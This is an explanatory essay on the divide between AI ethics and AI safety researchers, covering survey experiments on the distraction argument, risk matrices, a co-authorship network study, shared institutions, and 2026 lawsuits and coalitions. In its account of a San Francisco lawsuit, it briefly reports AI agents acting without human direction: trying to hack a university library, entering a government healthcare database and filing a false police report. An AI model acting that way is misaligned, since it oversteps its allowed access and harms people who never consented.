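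It is unclear how many people refuse to cooperate. Bristow and colleagues believe that outright opponents of bridging are a minority, but they give no count. They report that some on the ethics side would cooperate if the safety side first acknowledged that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies, whether or not the risk is real. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, want the two sides to work on shared problems while openly stating the disagreements they can't resolve. They warn against having one group handle fairness and the other handle control, because problems that involve both would be overlooked.

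### Does talk of extinction distract people?

A *Nature* editorial in 2023 told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. In reply, *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of both Cambridge centres, asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. That is a fair question about what people should do, but it takes data to show whether talking about future risks actually distracts people from present ones.

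Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The 10,800 participants included 3,000 Americans in the first experiment, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Participants were randomly assigned to read five news headlines with short lead texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to a control group that read nothing. They then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

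The table shows how much the existential-risk headlines changed the ratings. A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values because they were testing many hypotheses.

| What participants rated | First or second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (p below 0.01) | +0.25 (p = 0.01) |
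| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (p below 0.01) | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

The headlines made people readier to believe AI could cause a catastrophe, but the other three rows give little evidence that this belief crowded out worry about present harms. The only notable fall is the 0.42 drop in the impact rating, which just misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The larger third study didn't reproduce it. Its participants also rated immediate harms as likelier than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

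This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which frightening stories make ordinary people forget about bias and lost jobs. But participants could give every risk a high score without having to choose between them, whereas a foundation with a fixed budget or a legislative committee with a fixed number of hearings has to choose. Hoes was careful to say in a University of Zurich release that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research, likewise treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

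There is little evidence about institutions. In the podcast, Bender recalls that the US Senate's AI Insight Forums devoted one of their nine sessions entirely to existential risk. That session took up lawmakers' time, but the topic did not dominate the forums, and nobody knows what the senators would have discussed instead.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) tried to settle the matter in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* by breaking the argument into premises. The paper's seven authors include Prunkl as well as Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and turns politicians' attention to future AI. A second premise is that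 these effects distract people from present harms.

They doubt nearly all of this and call the claims of distraction "largely unsupported". Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Executives were already powerful. As for politicians, California's governor signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks. They also cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found that interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown, judging by Google searches and continued funding for AI ethics organisations.

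That verdict fairly describes the evidence, but it doesn't establish that no distraction occurred. We can't tell from a few laws and a search trend how much more money or attention present harms would have received if nobody had been talking about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some distraction is possible and that some trade-offs are real. For instance, a developer worried about bias might spend the next month cleaning training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless. Krakovna's point about donors' motives applies to some of the money, but not to lawmakers' time.

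Campaigners have found a practical reason to talk about nearer harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of them from advocacy organisations, argue that messages about extinction haven't produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. A critic like Bender might welcome the change of subject but still suspect campaigners of using nearer harms to win support for their concerns about extinction.

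### One matrix for every risk

Sætra and Danaher wanted to replace the contest for attention with ordinary risk management. Risk managers define a risk as the probability of an event combined with its consequences, and plot each risk on a grid of likelihood against impact. They tentatively rated runaway AI as low in likelihood and very high in impact, and bias as almost certain to occur but lower in overall impact.

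Two principles then guide the response. Proportionality means matching the effort spent on a risk to its level, and alignment means that managers look at all the risks together so that the responses fit. Sætra and Danaher compare this with a chemical company that has to prevent spills this year and also prepare for the end of its carbon-heavy business. Sensible executives would work on both problems instead of splitting into factions. They could tolerate a risk, treat it, transfer it to somebody else or terminate the activity that causes it. In AI, a pause on training temporarily terminates the activity. A government that found extinction too unlikely to act on could acknowledge the risk and tolerate it for now.

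The framework lets a critic argue specifically that the other side gives existential risk too much weight, and lets the other side respond. But Bristow and colleagues think the camps differ mainly over the likelihood of AI escaping human control, which is one of the two numbers the grid requires. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction amounts to eight million expected deaths, while a one-in-a-billion chance amounts to eight. People who accept the first figure will put extinction above almost everything else, while those who accept the second will ignore it, and they can't use the grid to determine which figure is right.

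The impact scale isn't neutral either. Bias ranks below extinction because its total effect is smaller. Some AI ethics researchers object to ranking harms by total effect because it makes a harm matter less when it falls mainly on a minority.

Sætra and Danaher recognise that many people on the ethics side see the choice of which risks to measure as political. They ask both camps to separate the size of a risk from the political consequences of talking about it. They doubt this would satisfy the firmest critics, who take the phrase "existential risk" as a sign of a sinister agenda. Someone who believes the other side's philosophy descends from eugenics is unlikely to help them fill in a grid. Sætra and Danaher see a better chance, though perhaps a slim one, of a truce on a few policies of the kind Stix and Maas had in mind, such as audits of algorithms and bans on military uses of AI.

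## Has the divide narrowed?

The divide could narrow if researchers from the two camps wrote papers together, shared institutions, or campaigned for the same policies, and any of these could happen without the others. By late 2026 it has narrowed most clearly in politics, where lawsuits over harm to teenagers now include demands to restrict self-improving AI. Some institutions have also brought the two sides closer. The gap in research is measurable but probably smaller than the best-known figure suggests. That figure doesn't show whether the gap is closing.

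### Who writes papers with whom?

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing in general, and three specialise in ethics or safety. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to remove papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

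Papers that matched only safety keywords counted as pure safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the remaining 609 (9.5%) as mixed. Roytburg and Miller labelled authors the same way, by pooling the keywords from each author's papers. They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers, linking any two who had written a paper together.

Homophily, the share of links that join authors of the same group, was 83.1%. Roytburg and Miller take this to mean that over four in five collaborations are between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". That can't be right under their own labels, because 51% of the authors in the network are mixed. A pure safety author also could never have a link to a pure ethics author, because any paper they wrote together would contain a keyword that made at least one of them mixed. Homophily among pure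 authors alone would therefore be 100%.

So the overall figure must include the mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller don't explain how they counted them, but they probably assigned each one to either safety or ethics, because their other percentages fit a count with only two groups. They report homophily of 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors. Suppose there are only two groups, with 100 links between safety authors. The first percentage then implies about 36 links across the divide, and the second implies about 77 links between ethics authors. That puts 177 of 213 links within a group, or 83.1%, which closely matches the overall figure.

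If links were unrelated to the labels, only about half of them would fall within a group, so the figure still suggests that people write mostly with others on their own side. But part of the excess over half comes from how the labels are assigned. Two people who write a paper together both get that paper's keywords, and for someone with only two papers, one collaboration supplies about half the evidence for the label. Roytburg and Miller's statistical checks, which shuffle the labels or rewire the links, don't correct for this.

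The 51% figure is also uncertain, because the safety keywords include "testing", "validation" and "explainability", which could all appear in a paper on biased hiring software by someone with no interest in runaway AI. Half of the regular authors use both vocabularies, but fewer may work on both sets of problems. Roytburg and Miller also defined safety broadly. They told the language model to count a method for making chatbots produce less harmful content as safety research, so the authors they classed as safety researchers include many people who have never worked on existential risk.

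They also measured the distance between people as the number of co-author links needed to get from one to the other. The table shows the share of pairs connected by a chain of a given length.

| Pair of authors | Within 3 steps | Within 5 steps | Within 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two safety authors | 4.1% | 23.6% | 40.0% |
| Two ethics authors | 2.3% | 15.0% | 29.5% |
| One of each | 1.8% | 16.9% | 33.8% |

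In the real network, 16.9% of cross-group pairs of authors are within five steps of each other. When Roytburg and Miller kept the network the same but assigned the ethics and safety labels at random, the figure was 21.5%, and chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. But two ethics authors are less likely to be within five steps of each other than an ethics author and a safety author are, so some of the apparent distance between the camps probably reflects how scattered ethics research is. The share of cross-group pairs within seven steps is only one percentage point below the average for within-group pairs, and that difference isn't statistically significant.

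Roytburg and Miller's most alarming claim is that contact between the fields depends on a handful of people. The best-connected 5% of authors carry 88.1% of the shortest paths between the groups, but they still carry 86.4% when the ethics and safety labels are shuffled. Almost any two groups of that size in this network would depend on the same prolific authors, so most of the concentration is not specific to ethics and safety.

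When they removed the 200 best-connected authors, the share of paths that ran through the top 5% fell by 37 percentage points in the real network, by 39 with shuffled labels, and by 59 with links rewired at random. This contradicts their claim that connections collapse much faster in the real network than in random ones once these authors are gone. The change in homophily is more informative. It rose from 83.1% to 90.7% when they removed the top 400 authors, so prolific authors apparently account for a disproportionate share of the links between groups.

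Because Roytburg and Miller pool all the years, their results could look similar whether the camps were converging or diverging. Their data also include little of the most recent work, because two of the largest conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, hadn't yet published their official 2025 proceedings. To find a trend, researchers would have to calculate the same measures for each year, preferably with labels that don't depend on the papers that create the links.

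### Shared institutions

In November 2023, the University of Cambridge created the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which houses the two centres that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh ran in 2019 and a third centre, for human-inspired AI. The hope is that sharing an institute will lead the three to collaborate.

Each centre still has its own leadership. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's 2026 staff directory lists Cave as the institute's co-director and as academic director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and Sonja Amadae as director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Ó hÉigeartaigh has moved from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk to the Leverhulme Centre, but he evidently still works on human extinction. The listing for *Human extinction*, a podcast episode about his article on what could wipe out our species, describes him as a programme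 director at the Leverhulme Centre.

The centres also run a joint programme, AI: Futures and Responsibility, on how AI might have "long-lasting or extreme impacts on society". That wording specifies the effects but not how advanced the AI has to be, which is the kind of precision Prunkl and Whittlestone wanted.

The university justified the merger by arguing that new technologies could bring huge rewards or existential failures, and that managing them takes history, politics and ethics as well as technical knowledge. That reason is much more general than the 2019 comment's proposal, so the merger can't easily be credited to the comment. The two centres were also never a clear example of the divide, since their heads were already writing together.

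The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is a more direct attempt to join the camps. Roytburg and Miller, who addressed their paper to its members, welcome its mission but observe that its calls for papers still tend to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. With separate tracks, a fairness researcher could attend a conference and never hear a safety talk. Roytburg and Miller want the association to run joint tracks with mixed review panels, and workshops that require technical researchers and social scientists to write together. They also propose shared tests in which a model would have to both resist attempts to trick it into breaking its rules and treat different groups fairly.

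Roytburg and Miller say that governments get advice that favors one side of the divide or the other. In their view, the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concentrated on technical control and existential risk and largely neglected bias. They make the opposite complaint about UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which covers fairness but not catastrophe.

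Their verdict on the safety report is too harsh. The report has adjacent sections on bias and loss of control, and its contributors include Alondra Nelson as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. However, it classifies both problems as malfunctions. Many AI ethics researchers would object, because they think that biased software often accurately reflects an unequal society and that an engineer who treats the bias as a fault will look for the cause in the wrong place. People from both camps can contribute to one report and still disagree about what kind of problem it describes.

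### Alliances in Congress and the courts

In July 2025, allies of David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, tried to get Congress to penalise states that regulated the technology. As Justen recounts in *A guide to the AI tribes*, the populist Steve Bannon and Republican senators such as Josh Hawley fought the plan alongside Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren, and it lost by 99 votes to 1. A second attempt failed that November, after more than 290 state lawmakers had signed letters against it. Trump then ordered the Justice Department in December to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.

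The opponents had an incompletely theorized agreement of the kind Stix and Maas recommended. Bannon's wing of the right worried about jobs, children and religious values, and it could vote with Sanders without settling which worry mattered most. But this was an easy case, because the coalition only had to stop something, not decide what an AI law should contain. It also bridged left and right, which is a different divide from the one between ethics and safety.

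Several lawsuits from 2026 combine near-term and long-term concerns more directly. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June, accusing it of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and harming children, for instance by offering guidance on self-harm. In September, Florida asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, a request that was still pending in mid-November. Eight other states sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and a court order that would stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values.

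A ban on self-improving AI would do little for a teenager talking to today's ChatGPT. The harm is a near-term concern, but part of the remedy addresses a long-term one. The connection is presumably trust, since a company that can't keep a chatbot from encouraging self-harm doesn't look ready to control something far more capable. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had this sort of connection in mind, though there is no sign that the states' lawyers got the idea from them.

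On 12 November four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, went further and asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. The plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with AI agents that acted without human direction. Among other things, agents tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

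The plaintiffs then cite the companies' own leaders, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong," they add. Bender and Hanna had dismissed apocalyptic talk from AI companies as hype, but in this lawsuit a consumer group uses it as an admission.

The suit is weaker evidence that the divide has narrowed than it first appears. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, describes the plaintiffs as online safety and consumer advocacy groups, so they are campaigners with an interest in technology companies, not AI ethics researchers who have changed their minds. Their complaint also opens with loss of control, where an ethics researcher might have begun with discrimination. Swenson also reports their claim that dealing with the threats from advanced models has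 forced them to divert resources from other planned work. This resembles the distraction argument, except that the plaintiffs blame the models rather than the people who warn about them.

### More than two camps

These alliances are hard to describe as two camps reconciling, partly because there were always more than two. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) argue in *Views on AI Aren't Binary* that a simple split between ethics and safety is a poor model of the debate. Justen's guide also covers people who want to speed up AI, Trump's allies in the technology industry, and the populist right that distrusts them.

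Justen thinks both original camps have changed. After ChatGPT came out, AI safety attracted many new people and became less exclusively concerned with extinction. Its members now also worry about job losses, child safety and the power that AI companies are accumulating. The ethics camp has merged into a broader left-wing opposition to AI, which also complains about water, energy, copyright and the decline of critical thinking.

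The two sides' concerns therefore overlap more than they used to, but the people may not like each other any better. In Justen's account, this wider left tends to despise AI products, while the typical safety advocate likes technology in general and enjoys riding in driverless taxis. Justen discloses working for an organisation funded by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), so the account is an outsider's description of the ethics side.

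The AI safety community is also divided. Some people in it see Anthropic as a hypocrite that builds what it warns against, while others see it as a careful company that might get its competitors to act more responsibly. Anyone in the second group would find it hard to support a lawsuit that names Anthropic as a defendant. An ethics organisation seeking allies in AI safety would have to consider which of these groups might support it.

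Some ethics organisations have partly narrowed the divide. In September 2025, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp wrote in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that their organisation, AlgorithmWatch, takes the long-term risks of powerful AI seriously along with the current ones. But they still reject much of the way people focused on the long term talk about it, and their title continues "not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly human-level AI).

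Häggström, who once argued that the two camps could form a united front against reckless AI companies, has become less hopeful. In *The overlooked divide in the AI debate*, published in mid-2026, he wrote that the deepest disagreement among people who worry about AI is over whether it is dangerous because it is too stupid or because it is becoming too smart. People in the first group concentrate on bias and false answers, and rarely take the speed of progress seriously. He complained that some of them played down even Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic withheld from the public in April because it was so good at hacking.

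Häggström believes that governments will halt the race to superintelligence only under public pressure. He thinks critics who tell the public that AI is weak inadvertently help the billionaires they oppose. This is nearly the reverse of the distraction argument, and each side can now accuse the other of helping the companies.

Häggström's evidence about the first group is thin. He cites a Swedish newspaper columnist who accused Anthropic of crying wolf and an unnamed computer science professor who found his arguments too much like science fiction, and neither is obviously an AI ethics researcher. The choice between stupid and smart is also less stark than he suggests. The agent that contacted the Philadelphia police was capable enough to file a report on its own initiative, but the report was false. An ethics researcher would want to know who might have been wrongly suspected as a result,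 and a safety researcher why the agent acted at all.

How much Häggström's disagreement matters depends on the allies' goal. He wants to persuade the public, which is difficult if half of the people doing the persuading say that AI barely works. Allies need to agree on less to support a lawsuit or a vote in Congress, because they can want the same court order or law while holding quite different views of how capable AI is.
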